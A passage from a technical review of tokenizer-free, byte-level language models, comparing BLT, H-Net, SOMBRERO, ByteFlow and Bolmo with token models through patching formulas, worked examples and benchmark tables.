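With $\theta_r$ = 2 bits, this rule cuts the example before "cats" and "slept" but not before the "l", where the entropy falls. Pagnoni and colleagues used this rule for their largest model because the simple threshold worked badly on repetitive text. In one multiple-choice question, several answers contained the same long phrase. The first copy was split into short patches, but the small model predicted the later copies so easily that they fell into very long ones. This left the core few steps to process the answers. To limit this effect, they also cleared the small model's context at each new line.

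Both rules use only the bytes before the possible cut, so a boundary never changes when the text continues. A standard tokenizer's boundaries can change, which is why a token model could give the second "a" of `aa` a probability of zero. In BLT, when a prompt stops mid-word, the patch boundaries add no information about the next letter.

### From bytes to patches and back

The local encoder is a very small Transformer, with a single layer in most versions of BLT. It starts with a vector for each byte and adds hashed embeddings of the last three to eight bytes. Its attention can reach back across patch boundaries, so the state at a byte may already reflect earlier words.

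Cross-attention then combines the byte states of each patch into one vector. Unlike ordinary attention, cross-attention moves information from one sequence to another, in this case from bytes to patches. The encoder first makes a rough summary $r_j$ of patch *j* by taking the largest value of each number across the patch's bytes. It then adds a weighted sum of the byte states $h_i$:

$$p_j=r_j+W_o\sum_{i\in P_j}a_{ji}\,W_v h_i,\qquad a_{ji}=\underset{i\in P_j}{\text{softmax}}\left(\frac{(W_q r_j)\cdot(W_k h_i)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

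The *W*s are learned matrices, *d* is the number of entries in each vector being compared, and $P_j$ is the set of bytes in the patch. The weights $a_{ji}$ add up to 1. For "cats ", they might be 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, so the "s" would contribute most. A plain average would give each byte a weight of 0.2.

The core network is a large Transformer that processes the patch vectors from left to right, as a token model processes tokens. The local decoder then turns the core's output into bytes, using cross-attention in the opposite direction, from patches to bytes.

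The decoder must not use information from bytes it has yet to write, which limits the core outputs it can use. Kallini, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Byte Latent Transformer*, explain that only the last byte of a patch can use the core's output for that patch, while the earlier bytes use the output for the previous patch. If the patches are "The ", "cats " and "slept.", then at the space after "The", the decoder uses the core's output for "The " to predict "c". It keeps using that output, together with the letters written so far, to predict "a", "t", "s" and the next space. The core then processes "cats " and produces a new vector, which the decoder uses to predict "slept.".

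A small decoder uses the core's output to predict every byte in a patch, whatever those bytes turn out to be. In the largest model, the core has 32 layers and 6.4 billion parameters, while the encoder has 20 million parameters and the decoder 120 million. The decoder can handle the easy letters at the end of a word, but the core does most of the computation.

### Scaling against token models

Pagnoni and colleagues trained pairs of BLT and token models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on the same data. The token models followed the design of Meta's Llama 3, and each BLT core matched its paired token model in size and architecture. With patches of about four bytes, BLT's loss in bits per byte was equal to or lower than that of the token models at every size. BLT versions with fixed-length patches did worse.

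A tokenizer can lengthen its tokens only by enlarging its vocabulary, which also enlarges the model's output table. For example, Llama 3's vocabulary is four times as large as Llama 2's, but its tokens average only 4.4 bytes, compared with 3.7. BLT has no table of patches, so developers can lengthen the patches and use the saved computation to run a larger core. In one comparison at equal computation per byte of generated text, the token models had 3.6 and 3.9 billion parameters, while the BLT models had 5.2 billion with six-byte patches and 6.6 billion with eight-byte patches. The token models did better with little training, but BLT overtook them at around 1 trillion bytes of text. That is 2.5 times the compute-optimal amount for a token model of this size, and developers now commonly train for much longer.

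The largest comparison used models with 8 billion parameters and about 4 trillion bytes of text, with equal computation for training:

| Test | Token model | BLT, patches cut at spaces | BLT, patches cut by entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 77.6 | 75.4 | 79.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 53.3 | 49.8 | 52.1 |
| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | 79.1 | 79.6 | 80.6 |
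| PIQA (everyday physics) | 80.7 | 81.1 | 80.6 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 58.1 | 54.8 | 57.4 |
| MBPP (programming) | 40.2 | 37.6 | 41.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 31.1 | 27.4 | 35.4 |
| Average | 60.0 | 58.0 | 61.1 |

The results suggest that the two kinds of model are about equally good. More than half of BLT's lead in the average score comes from HumanEval. The conference version of *Byte Latent Transformer* (2025) also reports an average of 59.7 for the simple entropy threshold, slightly below the token model's. Pagnoni and colleagues lowered BLT's threshold from 0.6 to 0.1 after training because this improved its scores. The lower threshold produces shorter patches, so the model used more computation in the tests than its average patch length in training would suggest.

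### Spelling, noise and translation

BLT's clearest advantage is on damaged text. Pagnoni and colleagues altered HellaSwag by dropping or repeating letters, changing their case or putting spaces between them. The token model's score fell from 79.1 to 56.9, while BLT's fell from 80.6 to 64.3. Llama 3.1, a token model trained on 16 times as much text, also scored 64.3 on the altered test.

The translation results depended on how common the language was. On BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, BLT scored 9.8 and the token model 7.6 when translating from less common languages into English. But from English into widely used languages, BLT scored 17.5 and the token model 18.6. The largest loss was in Vietnamese, where BLT scored 23.7 and the token model 28.4.

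On CUTE, BLT scored 54.1 and the token model 27.5. The gap probably exaggerates the difference in their spelling ability. The token model scored 0.0 on questions about whether a word contains a given letter, where guessing yes or no would be right about half the time, so it must have failed to answer in the expected form. It also spelled out only 1.1% of words correctly, whereas Edman and colleagues had found that nearly all token models could do this. Pagnoni and colleagues accept that different prompts might have helped the token models.

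Access to letters did not guarantee that BLT could manipulate text. It spelled 99.9% of words correctly, so the letters clearly reach its output, but it replaced the right letter in only 48.7% of cases and swapped letters correctly in 11.5%. It inserted letters correctly in 7.6% of cases, about the same as the token model, and did worse than that model at deleting whole words, at 56.1% against 75.5%.

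### BLT and newer byte models

With 8 billion parameters, BLT is larger than the models in most of the newer comparisons, but its method of cutting patches no longer looks like the best one. At Google DeepMind, Zheng, Bashlovkina and colleagues (2026), in *Scratchpad Patching*, trained models with about 2 billion parameters on the same 400 billion bytes and changed little apart from the unit. These are their average scores on eight multiple-choice tests, with the saving in computation per byte compared with a flat byte model:

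| Unit in the core | Bytes per unit | Saving | Average score | With scratchpads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single bytes | 1.0 | none | 54.1 | – |
| Tokens | 3.7 | 4.1× | 55.9 | – |
| Fixed patches of 4 bytes | 4.0 | 3.1× | 52.9 | 56.2 |
| Fixed patches of 16 bytes | 16.0 | 5.7× | 48.0 | 54.2 |
| Patches cut at spaces | 6.3 | 4.0× | 54.5 | 56.2 |
| Patches cut by entropy | 6.4 | 4.0× | 53.2 | 55.3 |
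| Learned patches, as in H-Net | 4.8 | 3.4× | 55.4 | 55.5 |

The savings in the table apply to the models without scratchpads. The entropy-patch model scored 2.7 points below the token model with almost the same computation per byte, a less favourable result than at 8 billion parameters. However, this entropy model differs from BLT in that its own encoder estimates the entropy, and its patches are longer than those of the 8-billion-parameter BLT. Each model was also trained only once, and a single test of yes-or-no questions, BoolQ, strongly affected the averages. Without BoolQ, the entropy model would average 53.5 and the flat byte model 52.6, reversing their order.

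The last column gives results for a method by Zheng, Bashlovkina and colleagues that aims to reduce "patch lag", their name for the decoder's reliance on the core's output for the previous patch. The lag grows with patch length. The method runs the core on the unfinished patch whenever the next byte is especially uncertain. The decoder uses the result, called a scratchpad, for the next few bytes, and the model then discards it.

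Scratchpads raised every patch model's average and greatly reduced the differences between ways of cutting patches. Zheng, Bashlovkina and colleagues conclude that the amount and placement of computation may matter more than the exact boundaries. The evidence is good but incomplete, because the scratchpad models used 1.4 to 1.7 times as much training computation as their counterparts without scratchpads. At equal training computation, scratchpads still matched or improved the loss for three of the four kinds of patch, but not for learned patches.

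*Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026) found similarly mixed results in models with 350 million parameters. The model with fixed four-byte patches did better on character manipulation, the token model did better on factual recall and two multiple-choice tests, and they tied on the rest.

BLT also still generates text slowly, because its decoder produces one byte at a time. Kallini and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter versions that write bytes in blocks. With blocks of 16 bytes, the estimated memory traffic fell by 87–92%, but the MMLU score dropped from 41.2 to 37.1. A second method lets the decoder of an unmodified BLT draft bytes past the end of a patch, then checks them with the full model. It reduced memory traffic by up to 77% with no loss in task performance. This suggests that one output of the core can often guide the decoder through more than one patch, at least in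 predictable text.

### A core without a vocabulary

In BLT, training never compares the core's output with the rows of an unembedding matrix for words or word pieces, so the main argument for the token-space view does not apply to that output. The only output table is in the decoder and has 256 rows. A core network can therefore perform about as well as a token model's core without a fixed vocabulary at its input or output.

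This result rules out the strongest form of the token-space view, in which a language model of this quality needs vocabulary items to organise its computation. It leaves open a weaker form, in which networks trained on tokens organise their middle layers around the vocabulary because they have one, while BLT's core learns a different arrangement that works equally well. Equal scores cannot settle this, and Pagnoni and colleagues did not compare hidden states. Their two 8-billion-parameter models would suit such a comparison because they share their training data and the design of their largest part. Researchers could compare the core's states with the token model's where a patch and a token end on the same byte.

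BLT is a poor test of whether the middle layers need word-sized units, because its encoder already supplies them. Many patches begin where words begin, and the average patch is 4.5 bytes, almost exactly the length of a Llama 3 token. The patching alone would therefore explain finding one state per word in the core.

Some results suggest that the units don't have to be exactly the size of a word. BLT with eight-byte patches, longer than the average English word and its space, was well behind a Llama 2-style token model at 1 billion parameters but ahead at 7 billion. Lowering the entropy threshold after training also improved BLT's scores, although the core then received shorter patches than it had trained on. Token models usually do worse when their text is split more finely than usual. The comparison is not quite fair, because BLT's patches vary with context throughout training, and shorter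 patches also give the core more steps.

The DeepMind study used much longer patches of 16 bytes, which cover about three English words and cut through words at arbitrary points. The model did badly without scratchpads but matched the flat byte model with them, at 54.2 against 54.1. The scratchpads restored some computation inside words, often near the start, where letters are hard to predict, so the core still ran partly at roughly word scale. But later patches could not use the scratchpads and had to get all their information about earlier text from the 16-byte patch vectors. The core may therefore need to run about once per word but not need to store its results in units that match words. No one appears to have tested these two requirements separately.

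### Moving layers between bytes and words

BLT's difficulty with inserting and swapping letters might come from too little training on such tasks or from the word-like units in its core. *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) tested the second explanation by training small models that differed in which layers worked on bytes and which on words.

All of Edman and Fraser's models except the token-based one read and write bytes. A byte-level layer updates the state at every byte. A word-level layer works only at one position per word, marked by a space, and leaves the states at all other bytes unchanged. Edman and Fraser could also assign a layer's attention and feed-forward network to bytes or words separately.

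The smaller models had 12 layers and about 100 million parameters, and learned from 1 billion words of English. Edman and Fraser then gave them further training on CUTE tasks, with 500 examples of each. One copy of each model trained only on these examples, and another on a mixture in which they made up 1% of the data. The last column is an average of three general tests of science questions, everyday physics and predicting the last word of a passage:

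| Order of layers | CUTE examples only | Mixed training | CUTE average | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 byte | 94.0 | 31.2 | 62.6 | 41.2 |
| 1 byte, 6 word, 5 byte | 78.5 | 23.0 | 50.8 | 37.7 |
| 5 byte, 6 word, 1 byte | 16.6 | 27.4 | 22.0 | 40.5 |
| 1 byte, 10 word, 1 byte | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 39.8 |
| The same, but the ten have byte-level attention | 64.0 | 23.9 | 44.0 | 39.7 |
| The same, but the ten have byte-level feed-forward networks | 1.4 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 39.2 |
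| Token model | 35.5 | 23.1 | 29.3 | 42.4 |

These scores are not comparable with BLT's 54.1, because BLT had no special training on CUTE.

The flat byte model was clearly the best on CUTE, and the model with ten word-level layers in the middle failed almost completely, averaging 0.1. Restoring byte-level attention in those layers raised the average to 44.0, while restoring only byte-level feed-forward networks raised it to 2.6. The model therefore seems to fail mainly because its word-level layers cannot access individual letters when a task requires them.

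Word-level layers leave the states at ordinary letters unchanged, and the last layer can still attend to them. But to add a "b" after every "e" in "there", a model has to find its place in the original word, check the letter there and choose what to write next. One byte-level layer at each end is probably not enough for these steps. The order of the layers matters for a similar reason. After training on CUTE alone, the model with five byte-level layers after its word-level layers scored 78.5, while the model with five before them scored 16.6. With mixed training, the model with five before them scored slightly higher, so placing the byte-level layers late isn't always better.

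The score of 0.1 is weak evidence of how much spelling information survives in a word-level core, because the model with ten word-level layers seems to have failed to learn the tasks at all. After training only on CUTE, it scored 0.0 even on the yes-or-no questions and on the tasks that involve moving whole words. A model that had learned the tasks but lost the spelling would have answered about half of the yes-or-no questions correctly.

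The larger models, with 24 layers, about 400 million parameters and 4 billion words of training text, provide a better test. The design most similar to BLT had one byte-level layer, 18 word-level layers and five more byte-level layers. When trained only on CUTE examples, it scored 92.0, compared with 97.5 for the flat model. In mixed training, it scored only 17.8, compared with 55.8 for the flat model. A model with a word-level core can therefore still recover spelling, but it has more trouble learning to manipulate letters when most of its training concerns something else, as BLT's does.

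Interleaving the two kinds of layer recovered much of the loss. A model with the same six byte-level and 18 word-level layers as the BLT-like model, but with the byte-level ones spread through the network, scored 44.3 in mixed training and trained about twice as fast as the flat model. The improvement therefore came from where the word-level layers had access to letters. Wang and colleagues' flat byte model could tolerate pooling in its late layers, perhaps partly because 20 byte-level layers had already processed the letters.

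The design made little difference on the general tests, where the 24-layer flat model averaged 45.8 and the BLT-like model 46.0. The semantic-space and intermediate views predict this, since questions about science or everyday objects rarely depend on the letters once a model has identified the words. But the result supports those views only weakly, because models this small do not score far above chance on some of these tests, so real differences in ability might not show up.

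Edman and Fraser's word-level layers also depend on the spaces in English text. Their experiments cannot show whether the middle layers benefit from words in particular or would do equally well with other groups of about the same length. Edman and Fraser expect similar results in other languages that use the Latin alphabet, but possibly not in Chinese, which has shorter words, many more characters and no spaces between words.

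## H-Net: patch boundaries learned in training

BLT takes its patch boundaries from a separate model, and Edman and Fraser's models take theirs from spaces. H-Net learns its boundaries while it learns to predict the next byte. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (Hwang, Wang and Gu, 2025) reports that these boundaries fall mostly between words, although the model contains no rule about words or spaces. This is weaker evidence than it seems that language models recreate tokens when none are supplied, mainly because the next byte is usually hardest to predict where a new word begins.

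### From byte states to boundaries

Like BLT, H-Net has a local encoder, a core network and a local decoder. In the basic version, the encoder and decoder each have four layers of Mamba-2, a recurrent design that carries a running summary of the text from byte to byte. The core is an ordinary Transformer.

H-Net compares the encoder's state at each byte, $x_t$, with its state at the previous byte. Two learned matrices turn the states into the vectors $q_t=W_q x_t$ and $k_{t-1}=W_k x_{t-1}$, and the boundary score is

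$$p_t=\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{q_t\cdot k_{t-1}}{\lVert q_t\rVert\,\lVert k_{t-1}\rVert}\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. H-Net places a boundary wherever the score is at least 0.5. Suppose the vectors at the space after "cats" are $q_t$ = (3, 4) and $k_{t-1}$ = (0, −5). Their dot product is −20 and each has length 5, so the cosine similarity is −20/25 = −0.8, the score is 0.9, and H-Net places a boundary there. If $k_{t-1}$ were (4, 3), the similarity would be 0.96 and the score would be 0.02, too low for a boundary.

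Hwang and colleagues chose this formula because they expected neighbouring states to differ most where the context changes, such as between words. But training sets the two matrices, so the score can reflect anything the encoder detects.

The core receives only the encoder's states at the boundary bytes. This selection worked as well as averaging or cross-attention, which suggests that the encoder learns to gather information about the preceding bytes at each boundary. A boundary on the space after "cats" has the same effect as a BLT patch that ends with that space.

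### Training a yes-or-no choice

Training works by calculating how a small change in each of the network's numbers would affect the loss. A yes-or-no boundary blocks this calculation, because raising a score from 0.60 to 0.61 leaves the boundary in place and would change nothing. H-Net therefore mixes the core's output for each patch, $\hat z_j$, with the outputs for earlier patches:

$$\bar z_j=P_j\,\hat z_j+(1-P_j)\,\bar z_{j-1}$$

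Here $P_j$ is the score at the boundary of patch *j*. If one entry of the new output is 10 and the earlier mixture has 5 in the same place, a score of 0.6 gives 8 and a score of 0.7 gives 8.5. The loss now depends smoothly on the score, so training can raise or lower the score. Mixing also limits the damage from uncertain boundaries, since a patch with a low score keeps much of the earlier mixture.

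H-Net then repeats each mixed vector at every byte up to the next boundary. It multiplies the vector by a confidence $c_t$, which is $p_t$ at a boundary and $1-p_t$ elsewhere, but in a modified form:

$$\text{STE}(c_t)=c_t+\text{stopgradient}(1-c_t)$$

The stop-gradient instruction makes the training software treat the second term as a constant. With a confidence of 0.9, the result is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, so the multiplication leaves the vector unchanged. Training still calculates how a change in the 0.9 would affect the result, which gives every byte's score a training signal, even for bytes without a boundary. This technique is called a straight-through estimator. Finally, H-Net adds a transformed copy of the encoder's state at each byte to preserve the spelling, and the decoder predicts the next byte.

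The mixing step matters most. When Hwang and colleagues removed it, patch lengths fluctuated severely during training and the model's predictions became much worse. Removing the straight-through estimator did less harm.

### Patch length and the second stage

Left to itself, the network might put a boundary at almost every byte, which would save no computation, or at hardly any. An extra loss steers it toward a target of one boundary every *N* bytes:

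$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ratio}}=\frac{N}{N-1}\bigl((N-1)FG+(1-F)(1-G)\bigr)$$

*F* is the share of bytes that have a boundary, and *G* is the average score. With a target of six bytes, the loss is 1 when *F* and *G* are both 1/6 and 1.2 when both are 1/3. Training cannot adjust *F* directly, so it changes *F* by adjusting *G*.

With this target, the patches of the smaller one-stage model averaged 4.8 bytes in English, close to the 4.6 bytes of a GPT-2 token. Hwang and colleagues say that H-Net "naturally" compresses text to about the same resolution as a tokenizer, but the patch length is a compromise between the developer's settings and the prediction loss. One of those settings is the weight given to the extra loss. In *SOMBRERO*, Neitemeier, Serra and colleagues (2026) trained their own H-Net with a target of five bytes. Its patches averaged 3.95 bytes with the original weight of 0.03 and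 4.97 bytes with a weight of 1.

The core can itself be an H-Net. In the two-stage version, the first stage groups bytes into short patches, with a target of three bytes each. A second encoder processes these patches, computes boundary scores between neighbouring ones and groups about three of them into a larger patch for the innermost core. Two decoders then reverse the steps. In English, the larger patches averaged about seven bytes, short of the target of nine. BLT's entropy rule could not be stacked this way because it needs a list of possible next items, which patch vectors do not have.

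### Results against token models

Hwang and colleagues compared H-Net with token-based Transformers on the same educational web text, using equal computation per byte. One comparison model has H-Net's architecture but a fixed rule that cuts at spaces and similar characters. These are the results for the larger size, with an average over seven multiple-choice and word-prediction tests:

| Model | Parameters | Bits per byte | Average score |
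|---|---|---|---|
| Token model | 1.3 billion | 0.730 | 55.5 |
| H-Net, boundaries at spaces | 1.6 billion | 0.726 | 57.1 |
| H-Net, one learned stage | 1.3 billion | 0.728 | 56.2 |
| H-Net, two learned stages | 1.6 billion | 0.715 | 58.2 |

The two-stage model did best, but with only one stage, learned boundaries did slightly worse than the fixed rule. At the smaller size, the one-stage models with learned and fixed boundaries had the same loss, 0.755, compared with 0.756 for the token model. Most of the improvement over earlier patch models came from changes other than learning the boundaries. The original SpaceByte, which cuts at spaces, had a loss of 0.791. Giving it Mamba-2 outer layers and a larger core lowered this to 0.760 at about the same computation, and H-Net's changes to training lowered it to 0.755.

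The smaller two-stage model and the larger token model both averaged 55.5 on the tests. Hwang and colleagues describe the token model as twice the size, but it has 1.3 billion parameters and the two-stage model has 870 million. On a version of HellaSwag with altered letters, the larger two-stage model scored 40.9 and the token model scored 32.3.

Learned boundaries should help more in text without spaces. For Chinese and computer code, Hwang and colleagues trained models at the larger size and adjusted the number of layers to equalise computation. XWinograd, the Chinese test in the table, asks what an ambiguous word refers to:

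| Model | Chinese, bits per byte | Chinese XWinograd | Code, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token model | 0.740 | 59.9% | 0.338 |
| H-Net, boundaries at spaces | 0.748 | 62.9% | 0.316 |
| H-Net, two learned stages | 0.703 | 66.3% | 0.316 |

In Chinese, the two-stage model clearly beat both the token model and the fixed rule. Its larger patches averaged 5.8 bytes, or about two characters. In code, which has many spaces and brackets, the fixed rule worked just as well. The comparison with the token model does not isolate the effect of boundaries, because longer patches allowed a deeper core. In Chinese, the two-stage model's core had 30 layers, while the whole token model had 15.

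The DNA experiment produced the most striking figure, but it is weaker evidence about tokens because the flat models read single bases without a tokenizer. On the human genome, H-Net needed about 3.6 times less data than a flat model to reach the same loss. With a Transformer core, its final perplexity was 2.705, compared with 2.769 for a flat Transformer. Perplexity is the number of equally likely options that would be as hard to predict, so guessing evenly among DNA's four bases would give 4. The flat models had about half as many parameters as the H-Nets. In *dnaHNet*, a later paper on a genome model, Shah, Li and colleagues, some of whom also worked on H-Net, write that one reason to avoid tokens for DNA is that standard tokenizers break up meaningful sequences such as codons, the groups of three bases that specify the parts of a protein.

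### Where the learned boundaries fall

Hwang and colleagues examined the boundaries by eye in short English passages. The one-stage model placed most of them at spaces, much as the fixed rule does. The first stage of the two-stage model placed them at spaces and at the first few letters of each word. Its second stage formed whole words, numberings like "(ii)", and short phrases like "the backbone" and "such as". When they deleted some spaces, the one-stage model often still placed a boundary between the words, so it does more than detect the space byte.

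Other H-Nets followed words less closely. Neitemeier and colleagues found that theirs tended to put the boundary on the first letter of a word rather than on the space before it. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) gives an example from an H-Net with 1.3 billion parameters, which cut "checking" into "ch" and "ecking", put "the" in the same patch as "ecking", and spread "model" over three patches. This example may not be typical, because the paper uses it to show the advantage of a modified method.

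*H-Net++* (2025) gives one of the few numerical comparisons between learned boundaries and morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words. It uses expert divisions of words in Persian, which often attaches particles and endings to words. The original H-Net reached an F1 score of 68.4%, and an improved version reached 73.8%. A score of 100% would mean that the model found every division and added no others. Many of the learned boundaries, though far from all, therefore match morpheme boundaries.

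A similar comparison with token boundaries would be easy to misread. The fixed rule cuts English text about every six bytes, and GPT-2's tokenizer cuts it about every 4.6. If all the rule's boundaries also start tokens, the two agree at roughly 95% of bytes. A model that learned only to cut at spaces would therefore appear to have learned most of the tokenizer's boundaries, although the agreement would come from the spaces in the text. Like BLT, H-Net has no vocabulary of patches.

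### SOMBRERO: steering boundaries toward hard bytes

Neitemeier and colleagues propose a different account of what good boundaries do. A boundary triggers a run of the core, so it should come just before a byte that is hard to predict. They measure this with boundary enrichment:

$$B=\frac{\text{average loss on the byte after a boundary}}{\text{average loss on all bytes}}$$

The invented losses used earlier for " cats" were 1, 6, 2, 0.9 and 0.1 bits, an average of 2. If the boundary is on the space, the core runs before the "c", where the loss is 6, so *B* is 3. If the boundary is on the "c", the core runs before the "a", where the loss is 2, so *B* is 1. Moving the boundary by one byte changes *B* by a factor of three, although the patches are still about one word long.

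Their model, SOMBRERO, adds a loss that pushes boundaries toward hard bytes:

$$(1-P_{t+1}-p_t)^2$$

$P_{t+1}$ is the probability the model gave to the byte that came next. If this was 0.1, the loss pulls the boundary score at the current byte toward 0.9. SOMBRERO also repeats the core's outputs across the bytes before mixing them, so its mixing step uses the score at every byte. H-Net mixes the outputs patch by patch and uses only the scores at boundaries.

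Neitemeier and colleagues trained models with about 1 billion parameters on English, German, code and mathematics, and then a larger pair with 2.2 billion:

| Model | Boundary enrichment | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary at every fifth byte | 1.00 | 0.889 |
| H-Net | 1.19 | 0.670 |
| H-Net with the loss for hard bytes | 2.77 | 0.664 |
| H-Net with byte-level mixing | 2.61 | 0.657 |
| SOMBRERO | 3.04 | 0.657 |
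| Larger H-Net | 2.00 | 0.613 |
| Larger SOMBRERO | 3.13 | 0.613 |

The smaller H-Net's boundaries were hardly better than regular cuts at landing on hard bytes, presumably because they fell one byte late, on the first letter. Its loss was still far lower. Adding the new loss to H-Net more than doubled the enrichment but lowered bits per byte by only 0.006 (the text of *SOMBRERO* gives 0.037, which does not match its table). Byte-level mixing helped more, but it also moved the boundaries, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from better placement and how much from better training. In the larger models, placement made no difference to the loss.

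H-Net and SOMBRERO both scored higher than token models that used the same amount of computation. At the smaller size, H-Net averaged 40.2% on eight English and German tests, SOMBRERO 40.3%, and two token models 36.8% each. At the larger size, H-Net averaged 47.3%, SOMBRERO 46.3%, and the better token model 44.3%.

These results also cast doubt on whether H-Net finds boundaries by detecting changes of context. Neitemeier and colleagues suggest that the cosine formula helps mainly by delaying decisions. In an untrained network, the similarity of two high-dimensional vectors is close to 0, so every score starts near 0.5 and moves away only after the encoder has learned something useful. With byte-level mixing, they could replace the formula with a simpler score computed from one state, with almost no loss in performance. Zheng, Bashlovkina and colleagues also replaced the cosine formula in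 their version of H-Net, using a small network that receives both neighbouring states, and found training slightly more stable.

### ByteFlow: boundaries from a compression rule

ByteFlow places its boundaries at the bytes whose states add most to what the earlier states contain. Deng, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026), in *ByteFlow*, measure this with the coding rate, an estimate of how many bits it takes to store a set of vectors with a given precision:

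$$R(h_{1:t})=\frac{1}{2}\log\det\left(I+\frac{d}{\varepsilon^2}\,h_{1:t}h_{1:t}^{\top}\right),\qquad \Delta R_t=R(h_{1:t})-R(h_{1:t-1})$$

Here $h_{1:t}$ is the table of encoder states up to byte *t*, *d* is the number of entries in each state, ε sets the precision and *I* is the identity matrix. Suppose the first state is (1, 0), $d/\varepsilon^2$ is 1 and logarithms are to base 2. A second state of (1, 0) adds 0.29 bits, while a second state of (0, 1), a direction the first state does not cover, adds 0.5 bits.

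In training, ByteFlow keeps the 3,200 bytes with the largest gains out of every 8,192. This choice depends on the whole sequence, so knowing that a byte was kept reveals a little about the bytes that follow. Deng and colleagues say their model never has access to later bytes when it makes a prediction, but this does not rule out such a leak.

They then put several boundary rules into the same architecture, with about 600 million parameters:

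| Boundary rule | Bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Random | 1.04 |
| Fixed length | 0.96 |
| Spaces and punctuation | 0.94 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.92 |
| Entropy | 0.91 |
| Small trained network | 0.90 |
| Coding rate | 0.86 |
| Token model, for comparison | 0.89 |

The cosine rule in this table selects the bytes least similar to the bytes before them. It lacks H-Net's learned matrices and mixing step, so it is not a test of H-Net. The rule based on spaces also did much worse here than in Hwang and colleagues' experiments, where it performed as well as learned boundaries.

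Between the 600-million and 1.3-billion-parameter versions, all six question-answering scores rise by exactly 11.00 points for the token model and for each of three byte-level models. Separate training runs are very unlikely to produce this, so the scores deserve little weight until other researchers reproduce them. The losses in the table also call for some caution.

On the spelling benchmark CUTE, ByteFlow had much the same strengths and weaknesses as BLT. It scored 95.1% on one of the spelling tasks but only 16.9% on inserting letters and 10.1% on swapping them. Better-chosen patches do not appear to solve the difficulty with manipulating letters.

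### Meaning or difficulty

Deng and colleagues interpret a high coding rate as a sign of meaning. In their sample sentence, the highest values fall on the first letters of words and on important names, which they call semantically significant. But first letters are also the hardest to predict, and the "K" in "Katrina" carries little of the name's meaning.

The evidence from H-Net is ambiguous in the same way, because its boundaries could reflect linguistic units or only how predictable the next letter is. H-Net still places boundaries between words when there are no spaces, but the first letter of the next word is hard to predict with or without a space. It keeps "such as" together, but "as" is easy to predict after "such". Hwang and colleagues themselves attribute the boundaries on first letters to predictability. Boundaries between morphemes are also ambiguous, because a new morpheme often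 begins where several continuations are possible.

Predictable text that still divides into words and phrases would help show whether H-Net's boundaries follow difficulty or meaning. Neitemeier and colleagues tried something close to this with the digits 1 to 9 repeated several times. SOMBRERO soon stopped placing boundaries, except where a digit was missing. H-Net followed this pattern less closely, which suggests that its boundaries do not depend on difficulty alone. But the digits contained no words or phrases, so the test could not show whether the boundaries follow meaning. In a sequence that alternated unpredictable digits with the letters that belonged to them, both models placed boundaries just before the digits, which were hard to predict but had no meaning. A better test would repeat an ordinary paragraph. If H-Net divided the second copy at the same words as the first, difficulty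 could not explain the boundaries.

The effects on performance suggest that the exact units matter less than either explanation implies. Cutting at regular intervals hurts performance in all three studies. But among rules that depend on the text, Hwang and colleagues found little difference between cutting at spaces and using one learned stage, and Neitemeier and colleagues found none between the boundaries of their two larger models. If the core needed particular units of meaning, these changes should affect performance more. The core's units can also be longer than a token. Neitemeier and colleagues tried target patch lengths from four to seven bytes and enlarged the core to keep computation equal. Both H-Net and SOMBRERO performed better with patches longer than the average token.

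H-Net's learned boundaries give some support to a loose form of the intermediate view. A network that has no vocabulary and places its own boundaries tends to form patches related to words, at least when developers set a target patch size of roughly one word. This does not support the token-space view, because spaces and predictability can explain why the patches resemble tokens without involving a vocabulary.

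Similar boundaries also do not establish that two models have similar hidden states. Boundaries determine when the core runs and which bytes each input can summarise, but not how the core organises its hidden states. For example, a trained and an untrained model with the same tokenizer have identical boundaries, but only the trained one has learned anything about the text. Haltiuk (2026) goes further in *Disentangling Language Modeling and Boundaries*, proposing that a byte-level model's boundaries and its next-byte predictions can change almost independently. He describes two experiments that would test this but has not yet run them.

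Hwang and colleagues did not compare H-Net's hidden states with those of their token models. They also built an H-Net around the frozen core of a Llama model, but its middle layers are the same as Llama's by construction. Comparing their separately trained models would be more informative. Researchers could pair the hidden states of those models at the ends of words, as they could with BLT and its matched token model.

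## Bolmo: a token model's core reused in a byte model

Bolmo is a byte-level model built around the core of an already trained token model. The Allen Institute for AI and three universities released it in December 2025 in two sizes. The larger version takes its core from Olmo 3, a token model with 7 billion parameters, and the smaller one from OLMo 2, with 1 billion. Minixhofer and colleagues call this kind of conversion byteification. It is in effect a large stitching experiment that adds new byte-level layers before and after the token model's middle layers.

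Bolmo reuses the core of a token model, Olmo 3, because developers of token models keep improving their data and training methods, and few groups have the resources to repeat that work for bytes. Converting Olmo 3 took less than 1% of a typical training budget.

### Replacing the lookup table

Like H-Net, Bolmo has a local encoder, a boundary predictor, a core and a local decoder, and the core receives the state at the last byte of each patch. The encoder has one recurrent layer and the decoder has four.

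In the first stage of training, the core stays frozen. The new parts learn from 9.8 billion tokens of text (about 43 billion bytes) to reproduce Olmo 3's behaviour on the same text. The encoder has to replace Olmo 3's lookup table, so the obvious target is the table itself: for the bytes of " cats", the encoder should produce the vector that Olmo 3 stores for the token " cats". Hwang and colleagues used this target when they converted a Llama model into an H-Net. Minixhofer and colleagues instead pass both versions through the first four layers of the core and compare the results:

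$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{encoder}}=\bigl\lVert \mathcal{M}_{:4}(\hat p)-\mathcal{M}_{:4}(t)\bigr\rVert$$

Here $\hat p$ is the sequence of patch vectors from the encoder, $t$ is the sequence of vectors from Olmo 3's lookup table, and $\mathcal{M}_{:4}$ stands for the first four core layers.

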